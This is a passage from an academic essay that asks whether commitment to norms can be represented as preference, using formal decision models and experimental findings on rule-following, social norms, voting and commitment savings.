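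U(a) = V(π(a)) + γ · N(a)

Here π(a) is the material payoff of the act, V is the value the person places on that payoff, N(a) is the social appropriateness of the act, and γ is the weight she gives to appropriateness. To measure N, Krupka and Weber asked people to rate how appropriate the acts were and paid those whose rating matched the most common one. This gave the raters a reason to report what they believed was the shared view, even if they disagreed with it.

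Let the nurse's material payoff be 0 for silence and, for telling her brother, whatever telling him is worth to her. Krupka and Weber's scale of appropriateness runs from −1 to 1, but to simplify the arithmetic, let telling score 0 and silence score 1. She gives appropriateness a weight of 8, so silence has a utility of 0 + 8 × 1 = 8. If telling is worth 6 to her, its utility is 6 + 8 × 0 = 6, and she stays silent. If the wedding is next week and telling is worth 10, its utility is 10, and she tells him.

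This model has advantages for a preferentist. It treats the rule as one consideration among others, allows for people who care about the rule to different degrees, and lets a researcher estimate γ from choices. It also predicts that the nurse will break the rule under enough pressure, as most people would.

But the nurse would make the same two choices if, instead of giving the rule a weight of 8, she cared nothing for it and the hospital fined staff an amount she valued at 8 for breaking it. When she tells, the model gives her a gain of 2 over silence, and nothing in it represents her having wronged the patient. A modeller could subtract something for guilt, which would make telling less attractive. But guilt is fitting only if she has done something wrong, and the size of the deduction doesn't show whether she has.

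A single weight on a rule also treats all reasons for breaking it alike. Many people think that a nurse may break a confidence to save a life but not for money. If keeping the confidence has a weight of 8 and saving the life is worth 10 to her, she will break it to save the life, but she will also break it for a large enough sum of money, unless the value she sets on money levels off below 8. The modeller could impose such a ceiling or exclude money before the weighing, as in the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of reasons that exclude other reasons.

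Another difficulty is that N describes what the group accepts. If the hospital repealed its rule and the staff came to think telling as appropriate as silence, N would be the same for both acts, and the nurse would tell her brother for any benefit, however small. That fits someone who follows local custom, but not someone who believes that patients deserve secrecy. A preferentist can replace the group's rating with the nurse's own. The term then represents her principle, but researchers can no longer find its value by paying people to guess the common answer.

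### Putting the rule first

Some people would say that their commitments have no price. A preferentist can represent them with a lexical ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Write each option as a pair (n, m), where n is 1 if the option keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks the rule, and m is what the option is otherwise worth. The nurse compares n first and looks at m only to break ties:

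(n, m) ≻ (n′, m′) if n > n′, or if n = n′ and m > m′

The first number in each pair represents whether she keeps the secret, and the second represents how well the option suits her. Silence is (1, 0), and she prefers it to telling whether telling is (0, 6), (0, 10) or (0, 1,000). Between two ways of keeping the secret, she picks the one that suits her better.

This ordering is complete and transitive, and as long as n takes only two values, a utility function can represent it, such as U = 2n + m/(1 + |m|). The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every option in which she keeps the rule scores above 1 and every option in which she breaks it scores below 1. If n could take any value on a continuous scale, for example to measure how fully she complies, no utility function could represent the ordering, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved for lexical orderings in 1954.

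Her commitment is harder to represent when outcomes are uncertain. Imagine that the nurse could move to a busier ward, which is worth 10 to her, but with a one-in-a-million chance that she will let a patient's secret slip. If avoiding breaches comes first, she must refuse, however small the chance. That violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, which implies that an otherwise better gamble would still be preferable if the chance of the worst outcome were small enough. The function above satisfies continuity when we use it to calculate expected utilities. It gives the busier ward about 2.91 and her present post 2, so maximising expected utility would mean moving. The function therefore represents how she ranks outcomes that are certain, but not her attitude to risk.

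A preferentist can give up continuity and score each gamble with a list of numbers, comparing later numbers only when the earlier ones tie. She would then have to give up the standard form of expected utility theory, but the reply never supported that. The verdict about the busy ward is harder to accept, since a nurse who gave absolute priority to avoiding leaks could hardly speak to a colleague. The nurse could avoid this by giving absolute priority only to never disclosing a secret deliberately, and weighing the risk of accidental leaks against other considerations.

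Rules also conflict. If a patient confides that he plans to hurt someone, confidentiality and the duty to warn require opposite acts. A lexical ordering has to put one rule above the other in every case, unless the modeller writes exceptions into each rule. The drafters of codes of professional conduct arrived at their many exceptions by arguing about what the rules are for, and a lexical ordering doesn't record that reasoning.

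### The last apple

A weight and a lexical ordering both require an option to keep its place in the ranking when the menu changes. Sen described a polite guest whose choices do not meet this requirement. She takes an apple when the fruit bowl holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because it would be rude to take the last apple.

Let x be taking nothing, y taking a particular apple and z taking another apple. The guest chooses x from the menu {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. No strict ranking produces both choices, since the first requires x to be above y and the second requires y to be above x. Nobody would call the guest confused, but her choices violate a standard consistency condition, which Sen called Property α: whatever a person chooses from a menu, she should also choose from any smaller menu that still contains it.

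In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), Sen modelled such people as choosing in two steps. Given a menu S, the guest first limits herself to a permissible part of it, K(S), and then takes what she likes best from that part. K(S) is the set of permissions P(A) that the nurse's duty of confidentiality changed, except that the guest imposes the limit on herself. With one apple, K({x, y}) = {x}. With two, every option is permissible, and she takes an apple because she likes them.

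Sen then proved that an "as if" preference can mimic self-imposed constraints of this kind. For each menu, the construction keeps the person's ranking of the permissible options and moves every impermissible option below all of them. The top of the new ranking is then the best permissible option, which she chooses anyway. For the guest, the "as if" ranking puts x above y when there is one apple and y above x when there are two.

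This result supports the preferentist less than it seems to, because it is too easy to obtain. When the rule depends on the menu, the "as if" ranking must too, and if we can use a new ranking for every menu, we can fit any behaviour. Even a man who picks fruit by rolling dice has an "as if" preference, with whatever he picked at the top. Sen himself thought that a formal equivalence left the more interesting questions about rule-following unanswered.

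Another of his examples shows that the equivalence can hide what a person wants. A man at a garden party sees the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he does not race for it and sits somewhere plainer. The "as if" ranking for his menu of chairs puts the comfortable one at the bottom. Anyone who read that ranking as a record of what he wants would wrongly expect him to be sorry if the host insisted that he take the comfortable chair.

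The nurse is in the same position. She will not tell her brother, but she might be delighted if his fiancée told him. A ranking that puts "he finds out" below "he doesn't find out" correctly predicts that she will stay silent, but wrongly implies that she hopes he won't find out.

### Building the rule into the outcome

The obvious repair is to describe the outcomes more fully. Sen distinguished culmination outcomes, which record only how things end up, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include how they came about. If we use comprehensive outcomes, we can give the nurse a single ranking:

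he learns from his fiancée ≻ he doesn't learn ≻ he learns because I told him

The guest also has a preference ordering. She ranks taking an apple that leaves another in the bowl above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Her choices satisfy Property α after all, because taking the last apple and taking one that leaves another are different options.

Moral philosophers use this method on whole theories and call it consequentializing. In "Structures of Normative Theories", James Dreier (1993) argued that we can take whatever a moral theory treats as relevant to right and wrong and count it as part of how good the outcomes are. A theory that forbids lying becomes one that ranks outcomes as worse if I have lied in them. Each person may have a different ranking, in which their own lies count for more than other people's. Dreier wanted to show that the division between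 consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, and other moral theories matters less than philosophers had thought.

Campbell Brown argued in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that consequentializing has limits. He analysed consequentialism as a combination of three conditions and, for each, described moral theories that violate it. Each condition has different implications for a preferentist.

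*Agent neutrality* requires a theory to use the same ranking of outcomes for everyone. A rule that forbids each nurse from breaking a confidence, even to prevent several breaches by her colleagues, violates this condition. Preferentists can ignore the condition, since nobody expects different people to have the same preferences.

*No moral dilemmas* requires every choice to include at least one right option. But a nurse who must either betray a patient or abandon a person in danger may do wrong whatever she does. A ranking of her two options always puts one at the top or ties them. It can represent which one she would choose, but the top-ranked option may still be wrong.

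*Dominance* requires, roughly, that a theory's verdicts in different choices fit together into one ranking. The guest violates it if we describe her options simply as apples, but satisfies it if we distinguish last apples from other apples. Whether a rule can satisfy *Dominance* therefore depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, no pattern of choice is inconsistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea counts as consistent if tea when coffee was available is a different outcome from tea when cocoa was available. John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The last apple then differs from an apple with others left, since manners give the guest a reason to care, but the two cups of tea are the same. However, this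 means we must judge which differences are worth caring about before we can construct the preference ordering. Edelman and colleagues made the same complaint about repairs to the preference framework.

These preferences are also hard to observe. "An apple that leaves another in the bowl" and "the last apple" can never be on the same menu, so no choice directly reveals that the guest prefers one to the other. Similarly, the nurse cannot choose between telling her brother and having his fiancée tell him. A preferentist who takes preferences to be overall judgements can accept this.

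### The same choices for different reasons

Each of these constructions can reproduce the nurse's silence when telling was worth 6 to her, but they make different predictions about what she will do next. In the table, the person who puts a principle first believes that patients deserve secrecy whatever the hospital's rules.

| Model of the nurse | Telling is worth 6 | Telling is worth 10 | Worth 6, and nobody could find out | Worth 6, and the hospital has repealed the rule |
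|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 8 on what the hospital accepts | Silent | Tells | Silent | Tells |
| Fear of a penalty worth 8 | Silent | Tells | Tells | Tells |
| Lexical priority for her own principle | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A separate ranking for each situation | Silent | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

An observer who had seen only the case in the first column could fit any of the four models to it. The columns on the right distinguish three of the models, but only because someone thought of those cases and knew which features to change. Proofs that some preference ordering matches a person's conduct generally have this problem. Such a proof shows that an ordering fits the choices already listed, but it does not show that the person chose for the reasons the ordering suggests, or that the ordering will fit choices added later.

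In "What Matters and How It Matters", Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2017) represent moral theories with a structure that includes reasons, and the same structure can describe a person. It specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context and ranks combinations of those properties. An option is permissible if no other option on the menu has a combination that ranks higher.

For the polite guest, two properties matter: getting an apple, and taking the last one. Her ranking of combinations is:

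{apple} ≻ { } ≻ {apple, last one}

With two apples in the bowl, taking one has the combination of properties {apple} and ranks above taking nothing. With one apple, taking it has the combination {apple, last one} and ranks below taking nothing. This single ranking covers both menus and also predicts the choice from a bowl of nine apples, which a list of menu-by-menu rankings cannot do. Replacing "apple" with "something nice" extends the ranking to the last slice of cake.

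Dietrich and List stress that two theories can permit exactly the same acts in every context and still differ about what matters. If a professional code happens to protect exactly what patients confide, two nurses might keep the same secrets in every case, one because patients confided in her and the other because the code requires it. A preferentist may answer that this difference is not worth recording because it never affects conduct, but it will affect what the nurses do after a lapse. The nurse who cares about patients' trust will want to apologise to the patient, while the one who cares about the code may think it enough to report herself to her supervisor. The preferentist can add apologies and reports to the list of choices, but then the two nurses no longer make the same choices, and the original ordering was incomplete.

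Her position is stronger if she treats preferences as real attitudes about possible cases rather than as summaries of past choices. Hausman's total evaluations are attitudes of this kind. The table then doesn't refute premise 4, because the four nurses have different preferences about cases that have not come up. But the structure that would let us predict those preferences is in the reasons behind them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claimed when they called preference a thin concept.

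### Heath's separate place for norms

The philosopher Joseph Heath would keep rules out of preferences altogether. In *Following the Rules* (2008) he started from the three elements of a standard decision problem, which are actions, states of the world and outcomes. People have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. Heath argued that they also have principles, which are about actions directly, and that decision theorists have no good reason to leave these out or convert them into desires. A rational person combines all three. In outline, the value of an act a is:

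V(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o) + n(a)

The sum is the ordinary expected utility of the outcomes o that the act might produce. The term n(a) measures how far the act accords with the person's principles.

The term n belongs to the act rather than to its outcome, and this can change what the nurse chooses. Suppose she could leave a note for her brother, with a 50% chance that he finds it, and his knowing is worth 10 to her. If she thinks of a betrayed secret as a bad outcome with a value of −8, the note has an expected value of 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1 and she leaves it. If she thinks of betraying a secret as a wrong act with a value of −8 whether or not he finds the note, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3 and she doesn't leave it.

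Heath's equation has the same structure as Krupka and Weber's, in which N also belongs to the act. They call the whole sum "utility", but Heath uses the word only for outcomes. A preferentist will say that Heath has changed only the label. V ranks all the acts open to the nurse, so it is a total comparative evaluation in Hausman's sense. She could restore the older form by listing "I left a note that betrays a patient" among the outcomes and giving it −8.

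That answer succeeds as a point about representation, but Heath can still reply that the two parts change for different reasons. If the nurse learns that her brother already knows, the benefit of telling him disappears but n stays the same, whereas if she comes to think that the patient has consented, only n changes. Someone who knew only their sum could not work out how it should change in either case. A preferentist can accept this by keeping the two parts separate in her model and calling their sum a preference. She then disagrees with Heath only about whether n should be called a preference.

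*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* goes further than Heath and reverses the usual order of explanation. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, it treats commitments as the basic units of practical reasoning and desires as ways of making them explicit. Its main example is Becker and Kevin Murphy's model of rational addiction, in which an addict maximises her utility over time but may give the future little weight. The chapter argues that people have commitments to their future selves, which limit how heavily they ought to discount the future. Such a commitment is hard to represent as one more item in a preference ranking, because it concerns how the ranking should treat all the other items. A smoker may want to care more about his future, but the chapter holds that he ought to care more even when he doesn't want to.

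### Anderson on "I" and "we"

In "Unstrapping the Straitjacket of 'Preference'" (2001), a commentary on Sen, Elizabeth Anderson objected to the broad concept of preference itself, arguing that economists who stretch the word to cover every motive lose the distinctions they need to explain cooperation. Her own explanation of commitment starts from identity, because a person has to settle who is acting before she can decide which principle it is rational to act on. A fishing crew that asks "what should I do?" does better by exceeding the catch limit, whatever the other crew does. If the crews see themselves as one group and ask "what should we do?", they should keep to the limit, because that is the best plan for the group.

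Several philosophers have used this idea to defend Sen's claim about goals. In the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), Hans Bernhard Schmid agreed that nobody can pursue another individual's goal without making it her own. But he argued that people also have shared goals, which cannot be reduced to the goals each has separately, so a person can act on a shared goal that is not her individual goal. According to *Don't Explain*, when people form what the philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls a plural subject, each of them may act against her individual preferences while the group acts in its own interest.

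A preferentist can answer much of this with Hausman's definition, on which preferences rank options all things considered. A skipper who keeps to the limit because "we" agreed to it prefers, in this sense, doing her part to exceeding the limit. She acts against her preferences only if "preferences" covers just what she would want on her own account. The broad concept is compatible with Anderson's distinctions, because we can still ask whether the skipper's preference comes from self-interest, sympathy or membership of a group. Anderson's complaint is fair against an economist who considers only the ranking, but Hausman's proposal doesn't require economists to do that.

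A case in which the preferences already agree is harder to answer. Two boats can catch fish only by stretching a net between them. Each gets 2 if both go to the good cove, 1 if both go to the poor cove, and nothing if they go to different coves. The skippers cannot communicate. Each prefers the good cove, but if she reasons individually, she should go wherever she expects the other to go, and the other is in the same position. Making them care about each other changes nothing, since the outcomes stay in the same order when each skipper counts both catches. Economists who study team reasoning, including Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, have used games of this form to argue that people reach the obvious answer by asking what "we" should do and then doing their part.

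An individualist can explain why a skipper goes to the good cove by supposing she thinks the other boat equally likely to go to either cove. She then expects 1 from the good cove and 0.5 from the poor one. But this treats the other skipper as though she chose at random, when the other skipper is trying to solve the same problem.

If Bacharach and Sugden are right, two skippers could have the same ranking of outcomes and the same information, yet one could have a reason the other lacks to choose the good cove. The preferentist could let people rank ways of deciding as well as outcomes. A skipper might prefer to reason as "we" with a neighbour and as "I" with a stranger. This would be a preference about her own reasoning, similar to a smoker's preference about his own desires. Anderson would ask whose preference this is, since a skipper who works out whether team reasoning benefits her has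 already taken up the standpoint of "I".

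## How do the norms people follow relate to what they prefer?

The reply depends on factual claims as well as formal ones. The factual claims are that people want certain norms to be in force, that some want to be restrained by rules, and that these attitudes affect how they act. Economists and psychologists have run experiments that bear on each claim, mostly without the dispute over preferentism in mind. Some of the results support the reply. In others, people maintain norms that most of them dislike, or endorse a norm and then evade it.

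### Obeying a pointless rule

If people kept rules only out of fear of punishment or concern for others, a preferentist would have no reason to count attitudes to norms among their preferences. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) designed a task that removes both motives. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light. They started with 20 money units, worth one US dollar in total, and lost a unit every second until they finished. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions said that participants would earn most by crossing as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for green. Crossing early carried no penalty and affected nobody else, and participants were alone and anonymous.

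Of the 7,732 people who did this task online, 65.6% waited, which cost them about half of what they could have earned. To check whether people were only repeating what they do on the road, the researchers ran another version with a grey waiting area and a cross instead of the traffic light. In that version, 59.7% of 1,251 participants waited. So did 60.2% of 103 students in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham.

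Some of the online participants first had to answer two questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by crossing. Of these participants, 57.8% waited, compared with 70.0% of those who went straight to the task. So some of the people who complied probably had not thought about how much money waiting would cost them, but most of those who had just worked out the cost still waited.

Gächter and colleagues explain compliance (C) by four motives, written C = f(R, I, S, P). R is intrinsic respect for rules, I is external incentives, S is social expectations, and P is social preferences, meaning concern for how one's conduct affects others. In the basic task, the incentives favour crossing and crossing affects nobody else, so only R and S can explain why people wait.

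To separate R from S, the researchers gave new participants five scenarios, in which the share of other people who disapproved of crossing ranged from 0–20% to 81–100%. 19% of participants waited in every scenario, 29% crossed in every scenario, 30% waited only once disapproval reached a certain level, and 22% followed no consistent pattern. The results were similar when the scenarios described how many other people waited. In that version, 20% always waited, 34% never did, and 31% waited if enough others did. After adding data from a replication, the researchers estimated that about 23% of people follow the rule whatever others do or think, which they treat as a lower bound on respect for rules.

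They then added the other motives one at a time, with different participants in each condition. Each row of the table keeps the features of the rows above it, except that the last row replaces the 10% chance with a 90% chance.

| What crossing early leads to | Waited | Waited whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 27% |
| The Red Cross loses a $1 donation | 61% | 39% |
| A 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
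| A 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

With a 10% chance of punishment, someone who crosses keeps 90% of the highest possible payoff on average, while someone who waits keeps about half. With a 90% chance, someone who crosses keeps only 10% on average, so waiting pays better. Together, the added motives raised compliance by 23 percentage points, much less than the 55% who waited without them.

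The task measures a first-order preference for complying with a rule that somebody else has set. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted such a rule to exist or to be the kind of person who obeys it. The result supports the reply only insofar as it shows that many people give weight to a rule as such. The finding may not apply to other populations or rules. Although the paper appeared in 2025, the researchers collected most of the data between 2014 and 2018 from American workers on one online platform, and did not register their plans in advance.

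Their findings agree with earlier ones. The original task, in which a stick figure passes five traffic lights, comes from Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), where 62.5% of participants followed the rule. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov compared waiting at the lights with behaviour in four standard games. In a public goods game, group members decide how much to pay into a common fund. In a trust game, one player sends money, which grows on the way, and the other decides how much to send back. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. An ultimatum game lets the other player reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing.

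Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that waiting was correlated with how people played these games, and proposed that people bring norms of sharing and cooperation into the laboratory and differ in how much they care about following them. If so, a player who gives half her money to a stranger may care less about the stranger's payoff than about doing what people are supposed to do. That would help the preferentist, because part of what economists had recorded as preferences over outcomes would be attitudes to norms. But the same correlation would appear if some people were keener than others to please the experimenter.

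In *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) later replaced the traffic lights with two buckets. Participants could put balls into either bucket, but the rule was to use the one that paid less. Across 1,138 participants in five countries, the average rate of rule-following was 56%. The task's results are fairly stable. When other researchers gave it to the same people twice, a month apart, the rates were 60.8% and 62.2%, and individuals tended to behave the same way both times.

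### Weighing a rule and treating it as binding

A person who waits at a red light may prefer complying to crossing, or she may think she has to wait. Work on legal norms by Hoeft and colleagues (2025) suggests a way to tell these apart. It contrasts the economist's view that a norm is one more consideration to weigh with Joseph Raz's view that a legal norm replaces some of the weighing. On Raz's account, a norm simplifies low-stakes decisions because people no longer have to consider everything that would otherwise matter.

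The two views lead to different predictions. If people weigh the rule against other considerations, they should break it more often as they lose more by waiting. If they treat it as binding in Raz's sense, small changes in that loss should make no difference, because the loss is one of the considerations the rule excludes.

Many of the people Gächter and colleagues studied seem to have weighed the rule against other considerations. Questions that drew attention to the price reduced compliance by about 12 percentage points. The share of people who waited regardless of what others did or thought doubled from the top row of the table to the bottom, so this "unconditional" compliance can still depend on donations and penalties. Some participants may still have regarded the rule as binding. To identify them, researchers would have to offer the same person several prices for crossing, but each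 person in these experiments faced only one condition.

Even that experiment would not settle the matter, because someone who waited at every price might feel obliged to, or might just have a lexical ordering that puts the rule first. Researchers would need other evidence, such as whether she thought that crossing would have wronged anyone, or that she would still owe compliance if she stopped caring about the rule. Gächter and colleagues found that people who are prone to shame were more likely to wait. That suggests some of them saw crossing as a failing, but a person can also be ashamed of looking bad when she has no duty.

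### Preferences that depend on other people

The people who waited only if enough others did, or only if enough others disapproved of crossing, fit a theory that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Bicchieri defines social norms by what people would prefer to do if they had certain beliefs about each other. A rule for situations of some type is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

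1. *Contingency.* The person knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
2. *Conditional preference.* She prefers to conform to the rule in those situations, provided that she has both of these expectations:
   - *Empirical expectation.* She believes that enough other people conform.
   - *Normative expectation.* She believes that enough other people expect her to conform. In some cases, she also believes that they want her to and may punish her if she doesn't.

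A norm exists if enough people have the conditional preference, but they follow it only if enough of them also have the expectations. A norm can therefore exist in a population where nobody follows it.

We can write the second condition as a pair of thresholds. Let e be the share of people she believes conform, and n the share she believes expect her to. She conforms when e ≥ e* and n ≥ n*. Suppose a skipper will keep to a catch limit if she thinks at least 60% of crews keep to it (e* = 0.6) and at least half expect her to (n* = 0.5). If she believes 70% keep to it but only 40% expect her to, she exceeds the limit. If she then learns that 55% expect her to, she keeps to it. The new belief changes her conduct without changing her conditional preference.

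Neither condition requires the skipper to want the norm. She might comply with the catch limit because the other crews comply and expect her to, yet vote to abolish it at the next harbour meeting. Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral rules, which people follow for their own reasons even if others do not. A nurse follows a moral rule in this sense if she would keep her patients' secrets even in a hospital where everyone else gossiped.

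Gächter and colleagues' scenarios give a rough idea of how common each pattern is. About 30% of participants had thresholds of the kind Bicchieri describes, and about 20% complied regardless. But each participant learned about only one expectation, whereas Bicchieri's theory requires both. Someone who learned that almost everybody waits might still have crossed because she assumed nobody minded. The researchers would have counted her as always breaking the rule, although she would have followed it if she had believed people cared.

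Gächter and colleagues also showed participants how earlier players had moved. Among people who repeated the task without seeing anyone else, 77% waited, compared with 55% of those who saw six others cross early. Seeing others wait hardly changed how many people waited. In an additional study with 490 people, watching others break the rule made crossing seem less inappropriate, but waiting seemed just as appropriate as before. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) again found that seeing others break rules led to more rule-breaking in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*.

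Conditional preferences are still preferences, so these results complicate the reply but don't refute it. A model that records only "she prefers waiting to crossing" will be wrong about a large minority of people as soon as their beliefs about others change. A conditional pattern also isn't evidence that people feel no obligation. Many people think they owe their share of a common effort only while others contribute theirs, and they would have thresholds too. In *Why do people follow social norms?*, Gross and Vostroknutov review conditional preferences, internalised norms and the desire to think well of oneself as explanations of why people follow norms in private. All three could motivate the same person.

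### Norms that most people do not want

Bicchieri's conditions allow a norm to survive even if almost nobody likes it, as long as people are wrong about each other's opinions. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Most people privately hold one opinion, believe that most others hold the opposite one, and therefore act against their own view, which gives others more evidence for the mistaken belief. For example, many white Americans in 1968 overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

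Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied pluralistic ignorance about women's work in Saudi Arabia. Husbands there often have the final say over whether their wives take a job, and in a national survey of young married men, only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in sessions of 30 from the same area, where each man knew about half of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how the rest of their session had answered, and about three-quarters underestimated how many had agreed.

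Half of the men then learned the true number. At the end, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had not learned the true number, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. Interviews were less common: 6% of the wives of informed men had been to one, compared with 1% of the other wives. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs.

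A separate experiment gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women who were told nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the malls. Of those who were told that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, 33% did.

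The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of the men in the national survey only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. Comparing the totals for lists with and without the statement about women's work gave an estimate of 80% support, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

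The survey question measures an opinion about what women should be allowed to do, which comes close to a preference over norms. Most of these men held an opinion opposed to the norm they were following, so an observer who inferred their preferences over norms from their conduct would have concluded the opposite of what most of them thought. The result is less damaging to the claim that commitment consists in preferences, because a husband who keeps his wife at home for fear of his neighbours' disapproval is not committed to the rule, and the reply does not imply that he is.

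It is unclear how much the men wanted the norm to change. A man can think women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife stay at home, and about two-thirds of the informed men took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, points to the same complication. It largely replicates the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but reports markedly different patterns for questions about how that work affects the family.

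The experiment also couldn't show whether the men had felt obliged to respect the norm. Bursztyn and colleagues define norms by the social rewards and sanctions that encourage some behaviour, so they interpret the change as a loss of fear. But a man who thought he ought to respect his neighbours' view would also have changed his mind when he learned that they didn't hold it.

### Choosing a rule

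In Riyadh, most people lived under a norm they had not chosen and did not much want. In the opposite case, a group has a rule because its members voted for it. If people commit to a rule because they prefer it, its supporters should comply whether or not it came from a vote.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested this with 276 students at Brown University in groups of four. For ten rounds, they played a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners from their group. If both players cooperated, they got 50 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 10. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would reduce the 60 points to 48. In about half of the groups, a computer chose at random whether to introduce the fine, regardless of the votes.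 Everyone learned whether the fine was in place and whether the vote or the computer had decided it.

The fine makes cooperation worthwhile only for players who trust each other. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 50p + 10(1 − p) on average, and defecting yields 48p + 40(1 − p). Cooperating yields more only when p is greater than 30/32, or about 94%. The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round with the fine.

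| How the student voted | The vote introduced the fine | The computer introduced the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Cooperative students were more likely to vote for the fine, so simply comparing groups that chose it with groups that did not would be misleading. Dal Bó and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing students who voted the same way. They calculated that introducing the fine by vote raised cooperation by 55 percentage points. About 4 of those points came from differences between the students in the groups. The fine would have added another 36 even if the computer had imposed it, and the remaining 14 came from the group having chosen it.

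A vote measures a preference over norms better than an opinion survey does, because a vote can change which rule applies. The vote in this study is still an imperfect measure, because the researchers kept the wording neutral. They never mentioned fines and called the two actions "1" and "2", so a student could have voted for a set of payoffs without thinking of it as a rule.

The top row matters most for the reply. These students had all voted for the fine and faced the same payoffs, but they complied much more often when their vote had counted. Wanting the rule therefore does not fully explain whether they complied. They may have felt obliged to keep a rule they had agreed to, or wanted to keep rules that their own group had made. They might also have trusted the others more, since a successful vote showed that the fine had support. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this last explanation and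 concluded that what players learned from the vote did not account for the effect.

The bottom row is evidence against one version of the obligation explanation. If a fair vote binds the losing side too, students who voted against the fine should have cooperated more when it won. They did not do so in the first round. They did for several rounds afterwards, but partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. Only 17 students voted against a fine that their group went on to choose, so this comparison is weak evidence either way. *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change*, which builds on this research, uses "democracy premium" to mean the effect of voting that remains after researchers account for who voted and what the vote signalled. This defines the premium by subtraction, as Gächter and colleagues define respect for rules, and a sense of obligation is only one possible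 explanation for what remains.

### Paying nothing for a locked account

Some people also choose restrictions that apply only to themselves. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) reports an experiment in which a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered 710 randomly chosen clients a new account. Except in emergencies, clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one, although it paid the same 4% interest as ordinary accounts and so gave them nothing in return for the restriction.

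Before the offer, the researchers had asked clients whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then 200 in six months or 300 in seven. Someone who prefers the 200 pesos now but the 300 in seven months can expect to be tempted by the smaller sum when the six months are up. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account than other women, although the result was significant only at the 10% level. Among men, the difference was small and not significant.

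After a year, clients who had been offered the account had increased their savings by 411 pesos more than a control group had, or about 80% of what they had started with. This is partly an effect of marketing. A third group received the same visit and encouragement to save but was not offered the account, and its average savings did not differ significantly from those of clients who were. However, clients offered the account were more likely to have increased their savings. Half of the accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit. But the owners of 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their target date kept their money in the scheme, which suggests that few regretted the restriction, though some may just have left the money where it was.

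Opening the account is good evidence that a client prefers to be bound, in the sense of wanting fewer options later. Some clients may have wanted the restriction to protect their savings from relatives' requests rather than from their own weakness. In either case, the study has no bearing on obligation, because the account, like Ulysses' rope, removes an option without creating a duty.

The researchers also sold clients a locked savings box to which only the bank had a key. Of the 202 clients, 167 bought one, although the box was easy to break open. A client who left her box intact when she was short of cash would have been following a rule she had set for herself, which is closer to commitment than anything the account required. The sales figures don't show how often this happened.

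The general finding that a substantial minority of people want some restriction doesn't depend on one bank, because other researchers have since tested many products of this kind. *When Commitment Fails* reports another Philippine experiment, in which clients agreed to pay regular instalments and chose their own penalty for defaulting. Average savings rose considerably. J-PAL (2021), a research network that evaluates anti-poverty policies, reviewed twelve randomised trials of 21 such products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

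### Endorsing fairness and avoiding it

Someone who wants a rule to hold may still want to escape it when it applies to her. In three small studies reported in *In a Very Different Voice*, Batson and colleagues (1997) asked each of 80 women students to decide which of two tasks, one attractive and one dull, she would do and which would go to another participant. In the first study, nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of 20 students gave themselves the attractive task. Few of them thought afterwards that this had been the moral choice.

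In the next study, students could toss a coin to decide. Of 20 students, 10 tossed it and 10 did not, and nine in each group took the better task. If all 10 who tossed the coin had followed it, and it was fair, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%. In this and later experiments, 85–90% of the people who tossed the coin ended up with the better task. They also rated their decision as more moral than did people who had taken the better task without tossing the coin.

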